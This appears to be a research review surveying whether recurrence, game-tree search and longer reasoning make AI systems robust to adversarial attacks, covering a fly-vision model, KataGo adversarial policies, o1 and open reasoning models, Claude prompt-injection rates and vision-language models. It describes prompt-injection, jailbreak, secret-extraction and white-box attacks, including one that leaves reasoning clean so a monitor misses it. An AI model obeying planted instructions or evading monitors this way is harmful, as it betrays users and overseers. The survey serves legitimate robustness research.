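The best recent evidence for recurrence comes from a different task. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on videos of an approaching object. A small classifier used each network's internal activity to predict whether the object would hit or miss the viewer. The attacker could repaint the object's surface, and the change stayed fixed to that surface as the object moved and grew in the frame.

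RAFT, one of the networks, estimates how each part of a picture is moving and then refines its estimate as many times as the user chooses. The team ran it with one, six and twelve refinement steps. They scored robustness as the average accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets, so a score of 1 would mean the attacks never worked. They also retrained RAFT on coarser input that imitates a fly's eye.

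| Refinement steps | RAFT, white-box ℓ2 attack | RAFT, white-box ℓ∞ attack | Retrained RAFT, ℓ2 | Retrained RAFT, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.531 | 0.631 |
| 6 | 0.657 | 0.703 | 0.516 | 0.651 |
| 12 | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.524 | 0.632 |

In the original RAFT, going from one step to twelve raised the score by 0.14 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.12 for ℓ∞ attacks, and required about three times as much computation. These improvements are large given that the motion network's weights did not change. Most of the gain came after the sixth step. A second kind of gradient attack also became less successful as the number of steps grew. But the retrained version showed no consistent benefit from extra steps.

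The gains also appeared only against attacks that use RAFT's gradients. A gradient-free attack gave scores of 0.784 with one step and 0.803 with twelve, a difference within the margin of error. Attacks transferred from other networks were about as effective against the twelve-step version as against the shorter ones. If refinement had made the network harder to fool in general, these attacks should also have become less effective, unless they were already too weak to show a difference.

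One comparison in the results points more strongly to hidden gradients. Under ℓ∞ attacks, surfaces designed for other networks lowered twelve-step RAFT to 0.741, while surfaces designed for RAFT itself lowered it only to 0.793, so an attacker with complete access to the network did worse than one with no access. With six steps, white-box attacks were stronger, as expected, lowering RAFT to 0.703 compared with 0.744 for transferred attacks. This is what would happen if twelve steps had made the gradient harder to use without removing the harmful surfaces.

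Garcia-Duran and colleagues do not say whether the attack's gradient passed through every refinement step, which would be the most useful detail to know. They tested only one trained copy of each network and did not test a feedforward network that used as much computation as RAFT. They call refinement a "candidate" for robustness to white-box attacks, which seems about right. A simple further test would be to design surfaces to attack the output of each early step and try them all on the twelve-step version.

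More computation did not reliably improve robustness across designs either. A much simpler recurrent network scored 0.616 under ℓ2 attacks, almost the same as one-step RAFT, while using roughly 1/50,000 of the computation. Twelve-step RAFT was also more vulnerable to fog and shaky video than the other RAFT versions.

### An attack and an illusion with the same cause

The fly study focused on FlyNet, a recurrent model with 45,669 neurons whose wiring follows a map of the connections in a fruit fly's visual system. This evolved wiring did not appear to make the model more robust to ℓ2 attacks. FlyNet scored 0.379, while two recurrent networks with similar dynamics but without the fly's detailed wiring scored 0.537 and 0.616. FlyNet updates its activity once per video frame, while RAFT refines its estimate many times on the same frames, so the two models use different kinds of recurrence.

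The researchers also worked out why the attacks on FlyNet succeed. The fly's motion detectors compare the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. For an approaching object, this gives

g(τ) = average of [ Cᵢ(t − τ) · Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ) · Cᵢ(t) ]

where C is brightness relative to the average, i is the point nearer the centre, j is its outer neighbour and τ is the delay. When a pattern spreads outwards, the inner point's brightness turns up at the outer point a moment later, the first product dominates and g is positive. A shrinking pattern makes g negative.

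Adversarial surfaces turned g negative although the object was approaching. The reverse-phi illusion, in which a moving pattern swaps light and dark from one frame to the next and appears to move backwards, also makes g negative. It works on flies, monkeys and people. The team then designed surfaces only to minimize g, without using the network, and FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. When they designed surfaces to maximize g, the estimate stayed above 0.8.

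Starting from an adversarial surface, the team looked for the nearest surface that restored the right answer. It was just as unlike the training surfaces as the adversarial one, so unfamiliarity can't explain the failure. The weakness lies in the quantity that the circuit calculates, and feeding the result back into the network would not help unless some other source of evidence could contradict it.

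### Next to adversarial training

The benefits of feedback and adversarial training are easiest to compare on CIFAR-10. Under a thorough gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a network with neither typically has close to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training alone brought the small network of Huang and colleagues to 42.31%, and feedback added at most 6.6 points. The best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% at the same budget, 26 points above the feedback network.

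Huang and colleagues used a small network from 2020, while the leading models benefit from more training and better methods, so the 26-point gap does not measure how far recurrence falls short. However, Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack, a tougher test than the one used on the feedback network, which would probably have scored lower under AutoAttack.

The retina filter's best result, 84.98%, would beat every model in that comparison if it were a white-box score. A filter with no learned parameters is unlikely to outperform years of work on adversarial training, so a score this high is a good reason to check how the attack was built. Choksi and colleagues report their ImageNet gains as changes from a baseline, and the RAFT scores are for a different task, so neither can be compared directly with these results.

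A recurrent network can also be adversarially trained. A fair test of what recurrence adds would train a recurrent network and a feedforward network of equal compute on the same attacked images, with the same objective. It would then attack the recurrent network using gradients through every iteration, gradients from its early outputs, and methods that need no gradients, and count the worst result. None of these studies did all of this. The largest gains came from the studies with the weakest attacks or the least complete controls, and so far only adversarial training has produced large improvements in image classification that hold up when the attacker knows the defence.

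## Go programs that search before they move

A Go program's user can choose how much computation it does for each move, from one pass through a neural network to a search of millions of positions. This makes Go a good test of whether deliberation brings robustness. More search helped against the best-known attack on these programs, but the attacker still won 72% of games at the largest amount of search tested.

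In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

### One visit of the search

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, it learned only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses both to look ahead. One visit is one round of that search:

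1. Starting from the position on the board, the search follows moves through the tree of positions it has already examined, each time taking the move with the highest score.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position and the network evaluates it.
3. The search updates its averages for every move along the way.

The score of a move c is

score(c) = V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

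V(c) is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions reached through c, and P(c) is the probability the network gave to c. N is the number of visits so far to all the moves available at that point, n(c) is the number to c, and α is a constant. The second term directs some visits to moves that have had few, especially those to which the network gave a high probability. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When the search has used all its visits, KataGo usually plays the move that received the most.

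KataGo doesn't look ahead at all when limited to one visit per move, and it plays about as well as a weak professional. It becomes stronger than any person at around 100 visits per move.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

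The adversary plays badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and on a public server it ranked among beginners. But it won most of its games against KataGo at every search budget tested:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move, so it wasn't winning by searching more.

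The adversary's win rate did not reach zero or clearly level off. The last two rows cover 50 games each, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 69 to 91% and 58 to 84%, so the drop from one to the other is uncertain. From 4,096 visits upwards, the adversary's odds of winning fell by slightly more than half with each tenfold increase in search. If that trend continued, cutting its win rate to 10% would take about 100 billion visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour on a powerful home computer, so each move would take more than a year.

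Two details of the set-up bias this estimate in opposite directions. KataGo ran the largest searches on up to 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a given number of visits somewhat less effective. The adversary, however, planned its moves as if KataGo did no search, so its predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the researchers let it simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move in all five, and simulating 100 visits was enough in three of them. If it had gone on to win those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. Part of the apparent benefit of search may therefore be due to the attack not being fully adapted to it.

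### The encircled group

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo plays black with 1,600 visits per move, and by move 10 it estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary starts a small square of white stones that a strong player would consider dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding black stones eventually form a closed ring.

From move 74, the adversary gradually encloses the ring from outside, which takes more than 100 moves. Until move 189, Black could save the ring and go on to win easily by playing a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might find. KataGo plays elsewhere, and White closes the last way out. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black can no longer recover.

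In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until late in the game. Often it collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The ring shape seems to cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The correct assessment was practically the same for both, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information about liberties travels round the ring through the network's layers without the network detecting when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. This is still a hypothesis, though the researchers found a few channels deep in the network that responded strongly to whether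 the ring was complete.

### Why looking ahead keeps the mistake

The same network supplies both V and P in the search formula. If it rates an endangered ring as safe, V stays high for moves that ignore the danger, and P may be low for the move that would save the ring. Extra visits mostly add evaluations with the same error. The search corrects this error only when it looks far enough ahead to reach positions where the ring is visibly lost.

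Searching further ahead quickly takes much more computation. If four moves are worth considering at each turn, looking six moves ahead means examining 4⁶ = 4,096 positions, eight moves means 65,536, and twelve means nearly 17 million. KataGo's search is more selective than this, but the computation still multiplies with each extra move, and an attacker can respond to deeper search by setting traps that take more moves to close.

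The adversary seems to have learned to do this. In games that an early version won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the fastest capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In games that the final version won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves (p = 0.014, with 25 games in each group).

More search does correct many of the errors. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an early adversary and went back to its last chance in each. They then gave it more visits:

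| Visits | Positions where KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

The final adversary's traps were harder to escape through search. In five positions from games it had won against KataGo searching with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Because these positions all came from games KataGo had lost, they overstate how often search fails, but they show that a misjudgement can persist even through a very large search.

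By contrast, a small amount of search defeated an earlier attack by the same team, which tricked KataGo into passing (declining to move) when passing would end the game in a loss. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only about 15% at 8 visits, and it stopped working by 32 visits because the loss was just one move away.

Search can also correct an evaluator's error in fewer steps if it reuses earlier results. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a puzzle in which a player must let the opponent capture several stones and then capture in return. The network misjudged this pattern, possibly because it was rare in the training games. A solver needed 522,342 search steps to find the solution, but only 46,557 when it could reuse patterns it had already worked out in other positions.

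### Three defences and new attacks on each

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of repairing the network itself. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

**Training on adversarial positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions containing rings. This worked well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also beat later versions that had trained on more such positions.

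One of their adversaries instead got KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo could normally respond by capturing one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made that recapture illegal.

The developer added positions from these newer attacks to the training. The two-stone trick's win rate fell from 91% to zero, and a new ring attack's fell from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained an older adversary against the updated network, using less than 1% of the computation spent on KataGo's training by then. The adversary used a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

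The team spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each defended version usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The ninth-round adversary, which no version had trained against, still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits.

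Training the attackers cost 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, which limited how many rounds the team could run.

KataGo's convolutional network relies on local patches. If that caused its trouble with rings, a vision transformer, which uses self-attention, might avoid it. The team trained one from scratch, and it roughly matched the best human players at very high search budgets. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and the original adversary, trained only on KataGo, occasionally beat it too.

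The transformer had only 16 layers, so a much deeper one might do better. But it also misjudged a ring on an 11 by 11 board, where distance should be less of a problem. At 512 visits, it gave White a 79.9% chance of victory in a position that Black was winning. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered that to 1.7%.

The table shows how often the new adversaries won at different search budgets.

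| Defence | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial positions, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 91% | – | – |
| Adversarial positions, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| Adversarial positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
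| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

Search and training work better together than alone. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The win rates of other ring attacks fell much less as visits increased. To judge how much search was helping, Tseng and colleagues compared these results with how quickly extra visits let a program beat a copy of itself whose visits were fixed. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies, even though the adversaries were far weaker players.

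The researchers suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that practises only against itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, so its opponents don't exploit the mistake. Training on particular rings then teaches the network about those rings but not the general concept.

A later design combines convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that this cut the ring adversary's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The improvement is substantial, but it was measured against a known attack, and the paper leaves other adversarial strategies to future work. KataGo's own defences did even better against known attacks before new adversaries beat them.

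### What people can do

People have also learned to use the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on both research teams, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several top programs.

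The defended versions were harder to beat, but not always by much. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one ring attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but only three with the larger ring at 4,096 visits. The vision transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

An attentive person can defend easily. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could avoid the losing mistakes virtually every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the outer stones close in. The variations of the attack that defeated successive defended networks make almost no difference to a human player. People examine far fewer positions than KataGo, so the amount of search can't explain their advantage. They recognise that the ring is in danger, which KataGo's network misjudges.

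This doesn't show that people are robust to adversarial play in general, because nobody trained an adversary against them. When the original adversary played people, it planned as if they were KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling people more accurately would have helped it much, but they did not test this.

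## OpenAI's o1 models given more time to reason

When a Go program such as KataGo searches for longer, it still relies on the network that made the mistake. A language model's reasoning also comes from the network under attack, but unlike KataGo's search, it can compare the attacker's words with a rule about how to treat them. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether more reasoning makes OpenAI's o1 models harder to attack. It usually did when the rule was clear, and attack success often fell close to zero. More reasoning helped little with requests that were not clearly allowed or forbidden, and altered images still fooled the model more than a third of the time.

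The team suggests that extra reasoning, which doesn't require developers to know the kinds of attack in advance, could avoid a weakness of adversarial training, which does. Nobody can list every wording that might mislead a language model, so developers train against the known attacks and attackers find new ones.

### How the tests worked

The main tests used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and the image tests used a version of o1 that accepts pictures. The researchers asked for different levels of reasoning effort and recorded how much computation the models used. They did not train the models against the attacks. Only the image tests included added instructions meant to make the model more robust.

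There were four kinds of task:

- Arithmetic: the model adds or multiplies two-digit numbers, or solves harder problems from a collection called MATH. The prompt tells it to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker writes. The attacker wants one of three wrong answers: 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7.
- Web pages: the model answers a factual question from a page that contains the answer, but someone has also planted instructions there to output a particular word instead. Hiding instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection.
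- Policy questions: the attacker seeks help that the model should refuse to give, or tries to make it break one clear-cut rule from OpenAI's specification for its models.
- Images: the model names the object in a photograph that is unusually difficult or that an attacker has altered.

Some attacks were fixed in advance, such as long prompts full of misleading examples. Others were adaptive. In one, a program built around a smaller reasoning model tried up to 25 times and used each failure to plan the next attempt. The team also ran a white-box attack and hired human testers.

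Most results are presented as maps of attack success. The horizontal axis shows how much computation the model used, on a logarithmic scale. The vertical axis shows the attacker's effort, such as the length of the prompt or the number of attempts, and colour shows how often the attack worked. The maps show whether extra reasoning still helps when the attacker tries harder, which a success rate measured at a single level of effort could not show.

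### Where attacks stopped working

In the arithmetic tests, longer misleading prompts worked better at any given level of reasoning, but the success rate at each prompt length tended to zero as reasoning increased. Instructions planted on web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned enough. In a more complex test with a series of pages, raising the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 hardly helped the attacker. The team suspects that this was partly because other messages came between the last page and the answer, so a better-placed attack might work better.

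In one example, o1 had been told to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker had filled with multiplication problems that all had the answer 42. The model's reasoning text mentions the pattern and the possibility of following it, then returns to the instruction to ignore the passage and multiplies 66 by 53 correctly.

For some of the wrong answers the attacker wanted, such as seven times the right answer, the attack's success rate rose with a little reasoning before falling towards zero with more. The model had to find the right answer before it could multiply it by seven, and at the lowest levels it apparently reasoned too little to do this. An experiment that covered only small amounts of reasoning would have suggested that reasoning made this attack more effective.

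The white-box attack replaced the attacker's words with numerical vectors and tuned them using the model's gradients. Ordinary users of o1 can't do this, but it gives some idea of the worst case. More reasoning helped the model resist the attack on nearly every task, but a few unrestricted vectors still brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. When the researchers limited the vectors to the size of those that represent real words, the attack still worked well with enough of them at the amounts of reasoning tested. The size limit also makes the attack harder to optimise, so the true worst case may be worse than these results suggest.

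In one successful white-box attack, the model worked out that the answer was 259, wrote that it should ignore the marked passage, confirmed 259, and then gave 42 as its final answer. The researchers had tuned the attack to change only the output after the reasoning. Deliberation can't protect an answer that doesn't depend on it, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

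More reasoning also helped against known tricks for getting round a model's refusals. The team combined 60 requests that o1 should refuse with 35 published tricks, most of them from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They scored each request by the worst tenth of the responses, as if the attacker knew which tricks would work best on it. The score improved almost steadily as reasoning increased.

### Requests that a rule does not settle

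The improvement on harmful requests disappeared when the attacker could reword them. The attack program succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. In a separate test, misleading examples succeeded less than 5% of the time with the original requests but up to 25% with reworded ones, and more reasoning did not seem to help against the reworded requests either.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the requests. Much of the information has both harmless and harmful uses, and the program usually began by removing any sign of bad intent from the requests. OpenAI's policy may then allow the model to answer, but the grader compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a success for the attacker.

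If this is right, thinking longer can't solve the problem, because the prompt doesn't reveal the sender's purpose. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who send a certain request have an innocent purpose. A model that always answers will help five people it should have refused, and one that always refuses will turn away 95 it should have helped. Thinking longer doesn't change either number. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a law that has gaps.

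Explaining failures this way after seeing them is risky, because any attack that persuades a model to answer has probably made the request look acceptable. The explanation would be more convincing if people who didn't know the outcomes had first judged which of the reworded requests broke the policy. But it fits the other results. More reasoning did make the model more robust on the rule from OpenAI's specification, which left little room for argument.

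Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview, without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They tried to make the model produce content it should refuse, such as extremist material. The team collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them on the other four.

| Reasoning level | Share of the other levels' 80 prompts that also worked here | Average attempts per successful attack |
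|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Testers needed twice as many attempts per success, on average, at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, so about 4% of attempts succeeded instead of 9%. These averages are rough because each level had only twenty successes. Prompts found at other levels worked about 20% of the time at each of the top three levels, so on this measure the benefit levelled off. These policies are less clear-cut than the arithmetic rule, and more reasoning made successful attacks harder to find but did not prevent them.

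### Altered images

Attack-Bard is a set of 200 photographs that researchers altered in 2023 to fool Bard, then Google's chatbot. They changed each pixel's color values by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They worked out the changes using other image models, expecting them to work on Bard too. The attack also worked 45% of the time on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images.

Zaremba and colleagues plotted o1's accuracy on these pictures but did not give the figures. McDonald and colleagues put the attack success rate at 46% initially (92 of the 200 pictures) and 39% (78 pictures) at the highest level of reasoning shown, by which point the curve had flattened.

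Some of that 39% may be mistakes that o1 would also have made on the original photographs, because any wrong label counts as a successful attack. More reasoning also raised accuracy on the unaltered versions and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Some of the seven-point fall from 46% may therefore come from better recognition in general rather than greater resistance to the perturbations.

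The result is still striking because the attack from Attack-Bard was so weak. Its images predate o1's release, so they could not be tailored to the model. By contrast, the white-box attack on the arithmetic tasks used o1's own gradients, and the attack program learned from o1's replies.

The difference may depend on whether the model can separate the attack from the task. In the arithmetic tests, the attacker's words sit between two markers, so the model can ignore them and still have the whole problem. An image perturbation changes the same pixels that show the object, so no instruction to ignore it can separate the two. This fits the view of McDonald and colleagues that checking a rule requires some robustness to begin with.

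### Too little reasoning, or too much

Reasoning models adjust the amount of reasoning to each input, and Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully control it. The human testers found a prompt that made the models reason less, and attacks then succeeded more often. The prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor could easily flag unusually short reasoning. Most of the other attacks did not shorten the reasoning, so they must have worked in some other way.

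At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model spent the most computation than in the typical case at the same setting. In these long cases, the model seemed to have got stuck in unproductive loops, and the attack program sometimes found distractions that used up the model's computation. The comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a confusing input could lead to both. A higher effort setting makes a model safer on average, but a developer can't take a long reasoning text as evidence that an answer is safe.

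### Repeating the tests on open models

Zaremba and colleagues gave little detail about how they lengthened the reasoning, and outsiders could not inspect o1. Wu and colleagues therefore ran similar tests on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a model reached the budget, they made it answer at once. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

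More reasoning again helped against prompt injection. In this test, a model had to carry out a task on a text while ignoring an unrelated instruction inside it. For example, it had to interpret a law on financial fraud without answering a question about what books are made of. One of the larger models, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of such instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Wu and colleagues credit the prompt, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data. More reasoning gave the models more opportunity to apply that rule.

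A larger reasoning budget also helped QwQ-32B protect secrets, a benefit the o1 study had not looked for. In 570 prompts, a user tried to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions. The model kept the secret about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest.

More reasoning made little difference on 450 harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning budget. This matches the o1 result, and Wu and colleagues also suggest ambiguity as the reason.

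These replications show that the effect also occurs in models other than OpenAI's and with other ways of extending reasoning. They provide less evidence about determined attackers, because Wu and colleagues used simple attacks that did not adapt to the models.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

All these gains concern the final answer. Wu and colleagues point out that o1's reasoning was hidden from the attacker, whereas anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, and some commercial services show it too. An attacker who wants a secret succeeds if it appears in either the answer or the visible reasoning.

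Longer reasoning gives it more places to appear. If each token has at least a probability p of giving away something harmful, the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is

P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In practice, the risk varies from token to token. A model may repeat a secret early on, in a note not to reveal it, and avoid repeating it after that, but later text can't remove a secret that has already appeared.

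When the researchers scored the reasoning text instead of the answer, robustness fell as the reasoning budget grew. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection dropped from about 90% to below 20%, and its score for keeping secrets fell by roughly 60%. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 20 to 40% across the models.

The steepest of these falls matters least in practice, as Wu and colleagues note. An attacker who plants an instruction usually wants to change what the model finally does, so it is harmless if the model takes up the instruction in its reasoning and then rejects it. A leaked secret is harmful, and so are dangerous instructions that a model works out in its reasoning, even if it then refuses to give them.

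Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can use tools while it reasons. A tool call takes effect immediately, so the model may have sent a message or deleted a file before it detects the attack. Wu and colleagues tested this with 750 prompts that contained instructions to call a particular tool. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all of them with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens but only about 87% with 8,000.

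This result is weak evidence for a general rule. The model had no real tools, only a prompt that let it write tool calls into its reasoning, and 100 tokens leave little room for a call. Wu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and recommend testing models with built-in tools.

Attackers may also be able to extract a model's hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal it at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

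McDonald and colleagues respond briefly to these concerns. In their experiments, a fairly small amount of extra computation brought large gains, so there is less reasoning text to expose. They also got gains by repeating a rule several times in the prompt instead of having the model write more. Having less text reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Repeating the rule avoids the leak, but the model writes no intermediate steps, so this is a defence of inference-time compute and not of longer reasoning. Neither point addresses tools.

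### Claude models with and without reasoning

More recent evidence comes from system cards, developers' reports on their tests of new models. Anthropic is the main source because it often publishes prompt-injection results for the same Claude model with and without reasoning, or "extended thinking" as Anthropic calls it. VentureBeat compared the disclosures published in spring 2026 and reported that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks and Google gave no figure for Gemini 3.

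The table draws on Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Opus 4.8 (May) and Opus 5 (July). Each cell shows the percentage of individual attack attempts that succeeded, first with reasoning and then without it, before Anthropic added any separate safeguards. The February tests used different attacks from the later ones, so the useful comparison is between the two figures in each cell.

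| Model | Card | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | February | 18.3 / 31.6 | 41.8 / 19.0 | 20.45 / 16.23 |
| Opus 4.5 | February | 0.3 / 0.7 | 28.0 / 35.4 | 6.40 / 5.06 |
| Opus 4.6 | February | 0.0 / 0.0 | 17.8 / 20.0 | 0.29 / 0.49 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | May | 12.71 / 45.26 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 50.7 / 47.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | May | 2.34 / 10.43 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 40.0 / 41.1 |
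| Opus 4.8 | May | 7.03 / 17.44 | 7.14 / 6.21 | 31.5 / 17.8 |
| Mythos Preview | May | 0.0 / 0.03 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 5.9 / 3.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | July | 0.31 / 0.29 | 2.25 / 6.04 | 0.93 / 1.01 |
| Opus 5 | July | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 3.70 / 4.30 |

Attacks succeeded less often with reasoning in 14 of the 27 comparisons, more often in 12, and equally often in one. Many of the differences are tiny. The large benefits are mostly in coding, where reasoning cut the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.6 from 45% to 13%.

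Reasoning clearly made models more vulnerable in two tests. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 as it operated a computer succeeded more than twice as often with reasoning as without it. For Opus 4.8 in a browser, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% to 31.5% with reasoning, and the number of test environments in which at least one of ten attempts worked rose from 60 to 81 out of 129. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance. Professional testers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, for which reasoning made almost no difference.

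The danger that Wu and colleagues describe, in which a longer chain of thought gives an agent more chances to act on a planted instruction, may not fully explain the browser result. The same model gained from reasoning in coding, where it also acts through tools. Whatever causes the difference depends on the setting and the particular attacks.

Reasoning also helped some Claude models and hurt others on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which measures how often at least one of 100 attacks succeeds against an agent with tools. For Opus 4.6, the rate was 21.7% with reasoning and 14.8% without. In the model's system card, Anthropic said that reasoning had made earlier Claude models more robust and that it saw no such reversal in its other tests of Opus 4.6. However, the same card shows that Sonnet 4.5 did worse with reasoning, both in a browser and when operating a computer. On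 the Gray Swan benchmark, reasoning then slightly raised the rate for Opus 4.7, from 4.8% to 6.0%, and lowered it for Opus 4.8, from 14.4% to 9.6%. By May, Anthropic considered the benchmark too easy for its latest models and the remaining differences noisy.

In the coding test, reasoning did more than delay an attacker who could keep trying. When Opus 4.8 reasoned, 17 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, compared with two when it did not. The attacker still succeeded in the other 23. With reasoning, each attempt had about a 7% chance of success, so if every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all 40.

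These comparisons only test reasoning on and off, so they can't show whether attack success would approach zero with more reasoning, as it did in the o1 arithmetic tests. Reasoning made little difference for Opus 5, the newest model in the table. When it operated a computer, attacks succeeded about 15 times in 2,800 attempts with reasoning and 11 times without, always in the same one of 14 scenarios.

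The change from one model to the next was much larger. In the browser test, attacks had a success rate of 4.3% against Opus 5 without reasoning, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8 with reasoning. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of those models' system card, reports that robustness to prompt injection improved again in the models that followed.

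## Vision-language models with and without adversarial training

More reasoning did little to protect o1 against altered photographs, and the attack still succeeded 39% of the time. McDonald and colleagues think the cause is training. They argue that extra inference-time compute helps a model resist an attack only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input, which adversarial training enables it to do. Their experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Their evidence is weaker for the further claim that extra computation makes a robust model more robust still, because in the clearest tests either the prompt contained the answer or the attack had already failed.

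### A rule is only as good as the picture

A vision-language model has two main parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model processes those numbers along with the user's text. Many vision-language models use an encoder called CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. An attacker who alters the pixels changes the encoder's output, and all later reasoning starts from that output.

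McDonald and colleagues illustrate the problem with an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. An ordinary model described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick a label based on this description, it chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The most robust model they tested described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude picked the wrong bird with little reasoning and "American coot" with more. Across all the altered photographs, extra reasoning did not help Claude when it worked from the ordinary model's descriptions.

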